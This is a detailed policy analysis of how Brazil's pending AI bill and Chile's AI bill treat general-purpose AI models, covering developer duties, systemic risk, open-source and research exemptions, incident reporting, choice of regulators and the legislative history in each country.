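Some duties apply to general-purpose developers regardless of what their assessment finds. Article 32 covers developers that offer their systems for use in other companies' services, for example through an API, which lets one program call another. They must cooperate with those companies for as long as they provide and support the service, so that everyone involved can reduce risks and respect the rights in the bill. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model could use this article to ask whether the developer had tested the model for bias against women. The developer need only cooperate "to the extent of their participation", so the two may well disagree about how much the developer has to do.

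Article 13 bans certain uses of AI, including manipulation that damages people's health or safety, material depicting child sexual abuse, and autonomous weapons. It also requires developers to take measures to prevent people from using their systems for these purposes. For a general-purpose model, this could mean training it to refuse such requests and blocking users who persist. The bill doesn't specify how effective the measures must be. This is one of its few requirements that developers limit what users can do with a system, rather than document the system.

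Article 19 would require systems that generate synthetic content to attach an identifier to it, so that others can check the content's origin. According to the Chamber's presentation, AI companies would also have to disclose which copyrighted works they used, let rights holders forbid the use of their works, and pay them. For a developer that trained its model on much of the internet, these copyright duties could easily cost more than complying with Articles 29 to 33.

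Under Article 18, a distributor or deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose counts as its developer and takes on a developer's duties. In the report of 3 December, Gomes rejected three amendments that would have removed the change of purpose from this rule, arguing that a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose to change. Regulators would have to decide whether a company that turns a chatbot into a hiring tool has changed the chatbot's purpose or used it as intended.

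### Open-source models and research

The bill has no general exemption for open-source models. Article 30 applies whether a developer sells its system as a service, builds it into a product or releases it under a free and open-source licence. The EU treats open-source models with systemic risk the same way.

Two provisions might exempt open models or lighten their obligations. First, Article 30 covers only release "for commercial purposes". A university that publishes a model for other researchers would probably fall outside it. A company that gives away its weights to attract customers to its paid services probably would not, though it could argue otherwise. Second, Article 1 directs regulators to create simplified regimes for open and free standards and formats, except those considered high-risk. The bill doesn't specify whether a model's weights are a "format", or whether systemic risk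 counts as high risk for this purpose.

The research exemption is broader. The law would not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Other laws, such as those on data protection and copyright, would still apply.

This leaves a gap for the most advanced models, which companies often use internally for months before releasing them. Both the Californian and the EU rules cover this internal use. In Brazil, a developer could argue that an unreleased model is still in testing. Regulators might reply that the company put the model into service once employees relied on it for daily work, but Article 30 would still not apply until the model was released commercially.

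### Reporting serious incidents

Article 42 requires all developers, distributors and deployers, including those of general-purpose models, to report serious security incidents to the sectoral authority. The article lists risks to life and physical integrity, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, grave breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to free expression, democracy or the integrity of information. Both a failure in a hospital and a wave of fabricated election material could therefore qualify.

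The duty to report incidents begins only after the sectoral authority sets a reporting deadline and criteria for judging severity. Unlike the European and Californian rules, Article 42 sets no deadline itself, and it gives the authorities no date by which to set one. An authority that receives a report can order the company to reverse or reduce the incident's effects.

Article 25 would involve no such wait. It would require companies that discover an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights after release to immediately inform the sectoral authority and the other companies in the chain. But this rule is in the section on impact assessments for high-risk systems, so the developer of a general chatbot could argue that it doesn't apply.

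### Who would supervise the models?

The bill creates a network of regulators called the Sistema Nacional de Regulação e Governança de Inteligência Artificial (SIA). It has four parts: the ANPD as coordinator, the sectoral authorities, a council for cooperation between regulators (Cria), and a committee of experts and scientists (Cecia). None of the authorities is subordinate to another. The ANPD issues general rules and represents Brazil in international AI bodies, while each sectoral authority writes and enforces the specific rules for its own field.

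Leaving supervision to the existing regulator makes sense for AI in a bank or a hospital, because that regulator knows the industry and already supervises the companies. But general-purpose models don't belong to a single sector. Article 47 gives the ANPD full powers over economic activities that have no regulator of their own, which would probably make it the main supervisor of model developers. Article 33 supports this reading, since it makes the ANPD responsible for approving codes of conduct for general-purpose systems.

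The ANPD's tools are better suited to high-risk systems than to models. Article 49 allows it to audit high-risk systems and those that produce relevant legal effects, but does not mention systems with systemic risk. The ANPD might have to show that a frontier model also belongs in one of the first two categories before auditing it.

Much of the detail would come later:

| Still to be settled | Who would settle it |
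|---|---|
| Which bodies belong to the SIA | The federal executive (Art. 45) |
| Which general-purpose developers get simplified duties or none | The ANPD with the rest of the SIA (Art. 33) |
| Lighter regimes for open formats, innovation and public-interest projects | The SIA (Art. 1) |
| Contents of the training-data summary | Later regulation (Art. 30) |
| Form of the identifier on synthetic content | Later regulation (Art. 19) |
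| Deadlines and severity criteria for incidents | Sectoral authorities (Art. 42), under general procedures from the ANPD (Art. 46) |
| Codes of conduct for general-purpose systems | Industry proposes, the ANPD approves (Arts. 30 and 33) |

Article 33 could have the largest effect because it lets the ANPD and its partners simplify or waive any of the duties on general-purpose systems, according to the risk and the state of the technology. They could use this power to spare a small Brazilian developer from rules meant for a company like OpenAI. They could also waive most of these duties for everyone without going back to Congress. Articles 29 to 33 do not give them a matching power to add requirements, so they would have to base stricter rules on their general powers.

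Self-regulation would cover some of what the bill leaves open. Developers may write or join a code of good practice to show that they comply with Article 30. Under Articles 40 and 41, companies can form associations that set technical criteria, and authorities must consider a company's voluntary adherence to a code when deciding on sanctions. The EU had independent experts write its code, but the Senate text lets companies write their own, so the quality of a Brazilian code would depend on how hard the ANPD pressed for changes before approving it.

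### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

A commission of jurists wrote the first draft of the bill, PL 2338. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, led the commission, which worked through 2022 and presented the draft in a December report, according to The Brazilian Report (2023). Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in May 2023.

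The earlier version, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), lists among its general principles the prevention and mitigation of systemic risks from intentional or unintentional uses of any AI system, or from unforeseen effects. The Senate-approved text reduces this principle to preventing and mitigating "risks and damages". Its new definition of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose and generative systems, ties the risk to fundamental rights, and omits unforeseen effects.

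A temporary Senate committee, created in August 2023, took over the bill. Mondaq's *Senate Commission Presents Substitute for Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that Gomes presented a preliminary text on 24 April 2024 that combined the bill with other AI bills. Several new versions followed, and on 9 July the committee postponed considering the bill. Brasil de Fato, a left-leaning news outlet, said that lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation (CNI), along with resistance from right-wing parties, had caused an attempt to vote to fail. In September the committee held a hearing on self-regulation, where speakers included representatives of the CNI and of a technology industry association from Washington.

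The version of 28 November was much more favourable to developers. Gomes described it as regulating more after the fact and much less in advance, and as moving away from Europe's "precautionary" approach. It made the preliminary assessment voluntary for most systems. It also excluded research and testing from the law, which Gomes said was to reinforce that the law primarily regulates the use and application of AI systems.

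The same version introduced systemic risk as a condition, which Gomes called a "filter," for the additional duties on general-purpose AI. This implies that those duties would otherwise have covered more systems. The report does not attribute the filter to any senator or company.

Senators proposed several other changes to the rules that affect these models:

| Proposal | Who proposed it | Result |
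|---|---|---|
| Exempt research and testing before release | Marcos Rogério, Laércio Oliveira | Partly accepted, 28 November |
| Change the rules on preliminary assessment | Mara Gabrilli | Partly accepted, 28 November: voluntary for most systems |
| Extend Article 30 to generative AI | Alessandro Vieira | Accepted |
| Require clear documentation and instructions in Article 30 | Alessandro Vieira | Partly accepted |
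| Limit the general-purpose duties to high-risk systems | Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas, Laércio Oliveira | Rejected, 3 December |
| Delete Article 31 on generative AI | Marcos Rogério | Rejected in effect on 3 December, accepted on 5 December |

The rejected proposal to limit the duties to high-risk systems would have changed the bill most. It would have returned the section to use-based regulation, because a developer would have had duties for its model only if the system fell into a high-risk category. Gomes replied that the text already made clear that the duties applied to systems with systemic risk. This is true of Article 30, but the duties to assess a system and to cooperate with other companies apply more widely. The systemic-risk limit may still have helped the section survive, because it gave Gomes an answer to senators who thought the rules covered too much.

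The largest loss was Article 31. In the 3 December version, it required every developer of a generative AI system, before commercial release, to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information. Developers also had to show the SIA evidence of these measures if asked in a formal proceeding. The article applied whether or not a system posed systemic risk, and it explicitly required mitigation, whereas Article 30 mostly requires documents.

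Gomes removed the article two days later, as recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The rapporteur cited freedom of expression, because the article linked generative AI to the integrity of information, a phrase that critics feared could justify censorship. Deleting only those few words would have met that concern and kept the duty to mitigate other risks. The English translation of the revised Senate text skips from Article 30 to Article 32.

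Some senators from the governing Workers' Party disliked the change. Randolfe Rodrigues said the party would raise it in the full Senate, and Humberto Costa argued that people who ask an AI system for an article should be able to trust the information in it. The bill's article on incident reports kept its reference to the integrity of information, because Gomes rejected an amendment to remove it.

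A change to the ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material also affects general-purpose developers. The November report described a ban on any system that made it possible to produce such material, whatever the developer intended. Taken literally, that could have outlawed an ordinary image generator if users found a way around its safeguards. From 3 December, the ban covered only systems whose purpose was to enable such material. Developers of other systems must still take measures to prevent this use.

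Some of the opposition had softened by the committee vote on 5 December. Two days earlier, Brasil de Fato listed the CNI, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill, but at the vote Gomes thanked the CNI for indicating that it agreed with the text, along with the banking federation, São Paulo's industry federation, a digital rights coalition and the cultural sector. Many of Brazil's best-known musicians and actors had signed a letter of support because of the copyright rules. General-purpose models drew far less attention in the debate than copyright, free speech and workers' rights.

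The committee approved the text after the parties reached an agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). In the full Senate on 10 December, Gomes recommended rejecting all remaining amendments, and the parties withdrew their requests for separate votes. Only four senators asked to have their votes against the text recorded.

Finally, the revised Senate text only authorises the executive to establish the SIA, whereas the version of 3 December established it directly. A new clause, Article 78, requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating. This is weaker than the review by Congress within three years that Marcos Rogério had wanted, because Congress can ignore the SIA's advice.

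### How the text would apply to a foreign company's model

Suppose a foreign company offers the model from the earlier example to Brazilians through a paid chatbot and an API, and the Senate text has become law without further changes. The model has 400 billion parameters and took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

The model is both general-purpose and generative under Brazil's bill because it can write, translate, program and answer questions, and because companies can build it into their products. The compute figure has no legal effect in Brazil. Article 4 defines a developer without reference to nationality, so the company must document its work, carry out the preliminary assessment, take measures against the banned uses, and cooperate with Brazilian businesses that use the API. It must also label the content that the model generates, once regulators have decided how to label it.

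The criteria that Article 29 prescribes could support either answer on whether the model carries systemic risk. The company might reason that the model will have little effect on fundamental rights because most Brazilians will use it for homework and office work and it performs no high-risk task itself. Or the company might conclude the opposite because it expects schools, clinics and courts to rely on the model.

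If the company finds no systemic risk, it can release the model without meeting Article 30 unless the ANPD notices the case and reclassifies it. If it does find systemic risk, it must meet the seven requirements before release. Publishing the weights for free would probably not help, because the company also sells access. The company would already know that it must describe the model and record its tests and remaining risks, but not how detailed the training-data summary must be or whether the ANPD will accept its existing European documents as proof of compliance.

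Suppose the model later helps criminals break into a hospital's network. Article 42 lists both interrupting critical infrastructure and endangering patients. If the responsible authority has set its deadline and criteria by then, the company must report the incident. Otherwise, it doesn't have to unless Article 25 applies to it.

Suppose a Brazilian company adapts the model to summarise court files and sells it at home. Under the Senate text, the company could become a developer by substantially modifying the system or changing its purpose, with far less work than the European guidelines require. If judges use the summaries to establish facts or apply the law, and this puts individual freedoms and the rule of law at risk, the system is also high-risk. The Brazilian company would then need a full impact assessment, even if the foreign developer had concluded that its much larger model carried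 no systemic risk.

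## Why has Brazil's bill not become law, and what might change in it?

Brazil's AI bill is not yet law because the Chamber of Deputies has not voted on it. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, appears not to have published a report or a revised text by early December 2026, so the Senate text is the latest public version. The Chamber could change the rules for general-purpose models, but it has focused much more on copyright, data centres and the choice of regulator.

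### Twenty months in the Chamber

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee on 29 April 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), the transcript of a later debate. As rapporteur, Ribeiro writes the committee's report and proposes the text that the other deputies vote on. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings from June to September 2025, followed by the report and then a committee debate and vote. The hearings ended on time. In October the committee began regional seminars, which its chair, Luísa Canziani, said would explore successful uses of AI in Brazil, but the report did not follow.

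On 9 June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished, the Chamber's agenda was blocked, and talks with the Senate were still under way, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. (An urgent bill that misses its deadline can stop the Chamber from voting on most other business.) By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections, Startupi reports in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

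By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber considers attached proposals together with the main bill, and the rapporteur may borrow from them. The bill was still in the Chamber as of 5 November, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026).

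The elections explain the delay from July onwards, but not why Ribeiro had no finished report eight months after the last hearing. Unresolved disputes, above all over copyright, are a more likely reason. In July 2026 the lawyers' institute IAB Nacional was examining the possibility that the Chamber would delete the whole copyright section (*Indicação 76/2026*, 2026). Ribeiro also had other priorities. In June he asked Congress to prioritise a bill with incentives for data centres, although he ruled out putting those incentives in the AI bill (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026).

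### If the Chamber amends the bill

Under Article 65 of Brazil's Constitution, the Chamber has three options. If it approves the Senate text unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. If it rejects the text, Congress shelves the bill. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate.

The Senate would then choose between its own wording and the Chamber's, but it could not write a third version. If the Chamber deleted Articles 29 to 33, the rules for general-purpose systems, senators could reject the deletion and send those articles to the president. But to add a compute threshold that the Chamber had not included, they would need a separate bill. The Chamber stage is therefore the last chance to add a new rule on frontier models to this bill.

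Motta's wish for a prior agreement is understandable because senators could undo the Chamber's changes. They also have reason to defend their own text, which their committee approved after analysing 197 amendments.

The deputies elected in October take office on 1 February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules of procedure, a bill that came from the Senate survives the change of legislature, but a special committee does not. If the committee hasn't finished by then, the new Chamber would have to create another one, possibly with a different rapporteur.

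### The executive's companion bill

Only Brazil's president may propose a law that creates federal executive bodies, so a senator's bill that does so could be struck down in court. This is probably why the revised Senate text merely authorises the executive to establish the SIA, the planned network of AI regulators. The executive has proposed a companion bill to cover the oversight system.

The rules for general-purpose models depend heavily on that second bill because the Senate text leaves much of their detail to the regulators. If Congress passed only the main bill, developers would have duties, but there might be no complete authority to explain or enforce them.

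Speakers at the Chamber's hearings disagreed about who should do this work. Some wanted a new regulator, while others preferred to strengthen the ANPD, the data protection authority, or Anatel, the telecommunications agency, because that would cost less. Dora Kaufman, who researches the social effects of AI, argued that no central agency could know enough about every industry. *Informação Técnica*, the Chamber's summary of the 16 September 2025 hearing by Carneiro and Fernandes, records that she wanted sectoral agencies and ministries to regulate AI, with a coordinator elected from among them every two years.

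Because general-purpose models don't belong to a single sector, each regulator could examine the products in its own field and leave the underlying model to somebody else. Kaufman's coordinator would only harmonise rules and share good practice, so her plan would need an explicit exception for models.

### What the hearings were about

Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça (2025) analysed the committee's twelve hearings in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. They work for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital-rights organisation that has a stake in the result because it sent the committee its own proposals, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). They present the analysis as separate from the organisation's position. The committee settled its work plan at the first meeting and heard outside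 speakers at the other eleven.

| Date in 2025 | Subject | Largest group of speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Concepts of AI and models of regulation | Companies and civil society, 33% each |
| 17 June | The same | Companies, 43% |
| 8 July | Fundamental rights | Companies, civil society and academics, 29% each |
| 6 August | Governance | Government, 57% |
| 12 August | National competitiveness | Companies, 67% |
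| 19 August | Infrastructure, funding and regulatory sandboxes | Companies, 50% |
| 26 August | The same | Academics, 50% |
| 2 September | Generative AI and copyright | Civil society, 40% |
| 9 September | The same | Civil society, 80% |
| 16 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | Government, 50% |
| 30 September | The same | Government, 43% |

(A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed.)

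Rodrigues and colleagues report that companies made up 33.1% of participation across the eleven hearings, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and academics 15%. The 15% is probably a slip, because the shares add up to only 97.4%, and averaging the figures for each hearing gives 17.6% for academics while matching the other three shares.

Civil society's high share at the copyright hearings does not show that digital-rights groups dominated them, because the researchers did not examine whom each self-described civil society organisation represented. The category could include a body like EGEDA Brasil, which its *Submissão à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial* describes as a non-profit association formed by and for owners of audiovisual rights.

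No hearing was about general-purpose models or severe risks. The researchers list six dominant topics: the balance between innovation and regulation, infrastructure and data centres, fundamental rights, copyright, digital sovereignty and governance. Labour is not on the list, although workers' rights had been prominent in the Senate. Systemic risk comes up in passing, in a list of tools for protecting fundamental rights that includes ways to reduce "biases and systemic risks" during development and operation.

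AI-assisted cyberattacks would have been a natural topic for the 16 September hearing on critical infrastructure, but the government's representative spoke mainly about AI in public administration, and the head of Serpro, the federal data-processing company, about control over the country's data. Marcos Ferrari, who heads the telecommunications association Conexis, wanted the law to exclude his sector, arguing that using AI to manage a network improves the service and doesn't affect fundamental rights. This is usually true when the software works, but a fault or an attack could cut off a hospital or an emergency line.

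Of the government, IBM and academic speakers that day, Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, came closest to discussing weapons. He pointed out that facial-recognition algorithms made for public services can also identify military targets. He took this to show that the law should focus on how people use AI. The example also supports rules for developers, because a regulator that checked only the declared use would miss the military one.

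### The engine and the car

Some speakers compared a foundation model to an engine and an AI system to a car. They wanted separate rules for each, so the law could assign different risks and responsibilities to the company that builds the model and the company that sells the finished product. Rodrigues and colleagues list the comparison among ideas Congress had previously ignored or barely explored.

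The Senate text already has a section on general-purpose systems, so the idea is less new than this suggests. But defining "model" and "system" separately would fix the text's inconsistent use of the two terms. The comparison to an engine is limited because an engine has one purpose, unlike a general-purpose model.

Kaufman also asked the committee to distinguish models from systems and "general" from generative AI. Almeida objected to the bill calling developers, distributors and deployers "AI agents", because the industry uses that term for software that acts on its own. Using it for companies could cause confusion now that such software is common.

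Several deputies also requested a hearing on generative AI, copyright and the integrity of information, according to a transcript from the Câmara dos Deputados. The last subject had divided the Senate, which deleted Article 31 because of the phrase "integrity of information". The Chamber could restore the article's duty to mitigate risks, but no published text shows that Ribeiro plans to.

### What each side wants from the general-purpose rules

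**Industry.** At the September hearing, IBM's Jonathan Goudinho called the duties in Articles 29 to 33 disproportionate. Goudinho argued that they apply even to free and open models, regardless of the developer's size or the model's purpose, and could discourage companies from creating them. IBM wanted the law to regulate the risk of a use rather than the technology. For example, the same language model might serve a shop or help a doctor make a diagnosis, and only the company using it controls the final risk.

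The Senate text is lighter than this description suggests. Article 30 applies only to systems with systemic risk that a developer releases commercially, and regulators can simplify or waive duties for others. Goudinho acknowledged these lighter regimes but said they were too vague and depended on later regulation. That criticism is fair, because a small developer can't plan around an exemption that doesn't exist yet. The Chamber could solve the problem by writing the exemption into the law.

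IBM accepted that developers should give deployers what they need to assess risks. If the Chamber made this a duty to provide documentation, its bill would go further than the Senate text, which requires such documentation only where there is systemic risk. IBM also asked for a "safe harbour", under which regulators would presume that a company complies with the law if it follows international standards. Companies would then not have to prepare separate evidence for Brazil. How well this protected the public would depend on the standards, and companies might prefer the weakest ones available.

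Some in industry also see benefits in regulation. In a study of the Senate text, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), argued that the lack of a specific AI law creates legal uncertainty, and called for clear rules that protect both innovation and fundamental rights.

Renan Gaya, from the ministry responsible for public management, proposed making the preliminary risk assessment compulsory for all AI systems, with an official, simplified method available within two years. The Senate text already requires general-purpose developers to carry out this assessment, so the proposal would affect them mainly through the method, which could settle how large an effect on people's rights must be to count as systemic risk. The objection is that developers would still assess their own systems, and the proposal doesn't require them to send the results to a regulator.

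Gaya also wanted private companies, like public bodies, to stop using high-risk systems whose risks they cannot mitigate. But the proposal covers only high-risk uses, so it could not block the release of a frontier model unless the Chamber extended it to systemic risk.

Civil society speakers were most active on fundamental rights. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, some participants held that the 1988 Constitution makes these rights non-negotiable, whatever the economic interest. Speakers also called for safeguards throughout a system's life, from design and training to use, which is an argument for keeping duties on developers as well as deployers.

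Opponents answered that excessive protection could hold back research and make Brazilian companies less competitive. The rights-based case deals well with discrimination or surveillance, which people already suffer, but gives less guidance on dangerous AI abilities that have not yet harmed anyone.

Almeida's proposal to give researchers access to samples of the training data behind language models used in Brazil would help, because outside scientists could look for new risks without relying on the developer's summary. They would learn less about what a model can do than by testing it directly, and developers would probably resist sharing data they regard as a trade secret.

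Cultural organisations and publishers mainly want to keep the copyright section, Articles 62 to 66, and be paid when developers train on their work. Most technology companies replied that licensing so much material in advance is impractical. They preferred to let rights holders opt out electronically, for example with robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should avoid. An opt-out does little for authors whose books are already in a training set, or whose work appears on websites they don't control. The companies also suggested paying when the results are used commercially, or paying through collective schemes. Kaufman warned that the present wording could mean the "death" of generative AI in Brazil.

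If the Chamber deletes the copyright section, rights holders will care much more about the general-purpose rules. The training-data summary in Article 30 would become one of their few remaining sources of information, but it applies only to systems with systemic risk, so they would have a strong reason to ask that every developer provide one, as the EU requires. In a debate reported in Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), Sérgio Branco of ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, called transparency about training data a tool of governance as well as a right of copyright owners. Branco also warned against requirements that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil.

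### The digital-markets bill

On 3 December 2026, the Chamber passed a separate competition bill for technology companies, PL 4675/25, which now goes to the Senate. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the bill would create a unit inside Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to investigate large digital companies. Cade's tribunal could then impose special obligations on them, such as making their services work with those of competitors.

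The bill applies to companies that Cade designates as having "systemic relevance", which concerns their place in the market. This is easy to confuse with the AI bill's "systemic risk", which concerns what an AI system could do to people's rights. A dominant app store might have systemic relevance without developing any general-purpose model. A start-up with a very capable model but few customers would probably not have it, even if the model were dangerous. Both bills could apply to a company like Google.

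Deputies rejected several attempts to limit Cade's powers. One amendment would have allowed designation only after a final conviction for breaking competition law, and another would have given Congress the final decision. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, Motta welcomed the result and stressed that the text forbids interference with content moderation or free expression.

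The Chamber passed the digital-markets bill despite growing US trade pressure, which Mann (2026) had reported two days earlier in *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote*. Foreign pressure alone is therefore a poor explanation for the AI bill's delay. The digital-markets bill's rapporteur, Aliel Machado, had also finished a text for deputies to vote on.

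## How does Chile's bill deal with general-purpose models, and what does the Kast government want instead?

Chile's AI bill regulates how people use AI systems but not the underlying general-purpose models. The version that President Gabriel Boric's government introduced on 7 May 2024 does not define such models, set specific duties for their developers or mention systemic risk. The Chamber of Deputies cut the bill from 31 permanent articles to 18 before sending it to the Senate in October 2025, but very probably did not add any of these provisions.

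The government of José Antonio Kast, who succeeded Boric in March 2026, filed a substitute amendment on 4 December 2026 that would replace the whole bill with a text meant to encourage AI. A newspaper summary of the amendment mentions no rules for powerful models.

### Four tiers of use

*Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024) contains the original bill and Boric's explanation of it. Article 5 of the bill sorts uses of AI systems into four tiers, much as the EU does.

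| Tier | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Seven kinds of system that conflict with fundamental rights | Banned |
| High risk | Systems with a significant risk of harming health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights | Allowed if they meet seven sets of rules |
| Limited risk | Systems with a lesser risk of manipulating, deceiving or misleading the people who interact with them | People should know that they are dealing with a machine |
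| No evident risk | Everything else | General principles only |

Article 6 would ban subliminal manipulation that damages people's health, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, biometric sorting that leads to unfair treatment, and social scoring. It would also ban live biometric identification in public places, except by the police, as well as the mass collection of facial images and systems that infer emotions in policing, border control, workplaces or schools.

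A high-risk system must have continuous risk management, suitable data governance, clear documentation, event logs, transparency, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. No authority has to approve the system beforehand, but if it doesn't meet these requirements, the company responsible must disable, withdraw or recall it.

The bill leaves the list of high-risk uses to the science ministry, which would issue it by regulation within 12 months of the law's publication, after an advisory council had proposed one. The council would update its proposed list at least every two years. The law would take effect on the first working day of the year after publication, so it could apply for months before the ministry listed the high-risk uses.

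The duties fall on "operators", which include the provider that develops a system, the deployer that uses it, and importers and distributors. The bill also covers foreign providers and deployers if people in Chile use what their systems produce, so it would apply to an American company whose chatbot is used in Chile, even if the company has no office there.

The bill exempts national defence and pre-release research. It also exempts AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system.

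### Where models appear in the wording

The bill defines 25 terms, including biometric verification and regulatory sandboxes, but not general-purpose, foundation or generative models. Its articles mention models only in the data-governance rule for high-risk systems that involve training models and in the definition of a "technology provider", which works with a deployer to supply software, tools, data or pre-trained models.

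This second definition would fit a company like OpenAI when it supplies a model to a Chilean business. But the bill's definition of an operator leaves out technology providers. They appear again only in Article 9, which expects them to help the operator withdraw a faulty high-risk system "cuando sea procedente" (when appropriate). A regulator might argue that a technology provider is one kind of provider, and therefore an operator too. Even then, the company would have no duty to test its model or document it for customers unless the model itself counted as high-risk.

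Boric's message describes the commitments that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others made to the US government in July 2023, including commitments to allow outside testing of their tools and share information about risks. The bill makes none of these commitments mandatory. The message also summarises the EU's AI Act by describing its four risk tiers, but does not mention the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which the European Parliament had approved two months before the message.

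Article 31 would affect companies that train large models more directly than any other article, and it would make their work easier. It would change copyright law to let anyone reproduce lawfully published works without payment or permission, but only to extract or statistically analyse data from large numbers of them. The message links this exception to the training of AI systems. The exception would not cover a "disguised exploitation" of the works, so courts would have to decide how to treat a chatbot that can reproduce a novel's text.

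### What the tiers can reach when a model has no fixed use

The high-risk rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the bill defines as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The developer of a general-purpose model can describe it as an assistant for everyday tasks, so the developer has considerable influence over how regulators classify the model.

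Risk management must reduce failures in light of this declared purpose, and data governance must suit that purpose. Only the rule on human oversight also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The developer of a homework assistant could therefore comply fully with the risk-management rule without testing whether the assistant would help someone make a pathogen more infectious.

The bill could still cover general-purpose systems through Article 7, which defines high risk by the danger of harm rather than by a closed list of uses. The science ministry could try to put the most capable chatbots on its list of high-risk systems. Their developers would have good grounds to object, because Article 5 classifies uses and a general-purpose system has no particular use. If the ministry won, the developers would have to follow rules written for products with a known purpose.

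A clause in Article 6 might unintentionally cover some models. It bans systems that are harmful or affect people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, especially children's, and doesn't require that to be the system's purpose. Taken literally, it could outlaw an ordinary image generator because some people use it to make fake nudes of their classmates. Brazil's senators narrowed a similar ban to avoid this problem.

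In every tier, all operators must observe principles close to those in Chile's National AI Policy. But Article 24 does not list breaking a principle as an infraction, so the principles would work mainly as guidance.

Article 13 covers serious incidents involving any AI system, such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure. Anyone who identifies an incident "may" report it to the data protection agency, which then informs the operator so it can respond. The article also sets a 72-hour notification deadline, which appears to apply to the operator's notice to the people affected. A developer that discovered on its own that criminals had used its model would apparently not have to tell the regulator.

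People harmed by the use of an AI system could also sue the operator, even over an open-source component that the bill otherwise exempts. The message describes this as liability for fault. Fault would be easier to prove if the law required developers to test their models, because a victim could then point to a missing test.

Suppose the foreign company from the Brazilian example also offers its model to Chileans, as a chatbot and through an API. The chatbot would probably be a limited-risk system, so the company would have to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. The model's training compute would have no legal effect under Chile's bill either.

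If a Chilean clinic then used the API to decide which patients to see first, that use would probably be high-risk. The clinic would need documentation and suitable data governance for a system whose training data it has never seen. Most of Article 8's rules are requirements for "high-risk AI systems" and don't specify which company must meet them. The bill has no equivalent of the European duty to document a model for such customers, or of the Brazilian duty to cooperate with them, so the clinic would have to rely on its contract for that help.

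Suppose instead that the company published the model's weights under a free licence, and criminals used a copy to break into the clinic's network. The open-source exemption would probably cover the company, because it had not supplied the weights as part of a high-risk system. The patients could still claim damages, but would have no other option.

### What the Chamber changed

The fullest account of the version sent to the Senate is *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a December 2025 analysis by two law professors and a mathematician at the Universidad Católica in Santiago. They report that the Chamber merged the bill with a motion that deputies had introduced in April 2023, and that the government proposed amendments five times. The committee in charge heard more than 35 people and organisations in 2023 and 2024.

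The text that reached the Senate had six titles, down from ten, and one transitional article. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, it still classified uses by risk and kept rules on scope, definitions, principles, support for innovation, confidentiality and penalties. Their outline includes no part on models. They also complain that the bill's design ignores "la realidad técnica de los modelos fundacionales" (the technical reality of foundation models), so the Chamber probably added no rules for these models.

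Deputies therefore had well over a year to copy the European chapter on models and apparently chose not to. A shorter law was easier to agree on, and much of the pressure on them was to remove duties.

### The argument over the bill in Chile

Amunátegui and colleagues object mainly that a single framework for all AI pays too little attention to each sector's existing rules, and that legislators cannot classify risks in advance by what a system does, now that one model can do so many things. They think the bill creates uncertainty that discourages local investment and still fails to protect people's rights.

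The second objection is right about general-purpose models, but it doesn't justify rejecting all risk tiers, since some uses, such as scoring loan applicants, carry known risks whichever model is used. The evidence on investment is also thin, because the paper relies heavily on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which concerns much larger economies than Chile's and a much longer law than the Chilean bill.

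The paper proposes replacing risk categories with rules for each sector and general technical standards for how developers build models. The standards matter more for frontier models because they would apply to the developer whatever its customers did. Sector rules alone could leave the underlying model without a supervisor, as in the sectoral plan that Kaufman proposed for Brazil.

The protection from such standards would depend on what they required. A standard on data quality would help the clinic, but only one that included tests for dangerous abilities would address models that help with weapons or cyberattacks. The paper calls for a law that can work alongside other countries' rules, so Chile would probably adopt standards written abroad. That makes sense for a country with a small AI industry, but Chile would have little say in their content.

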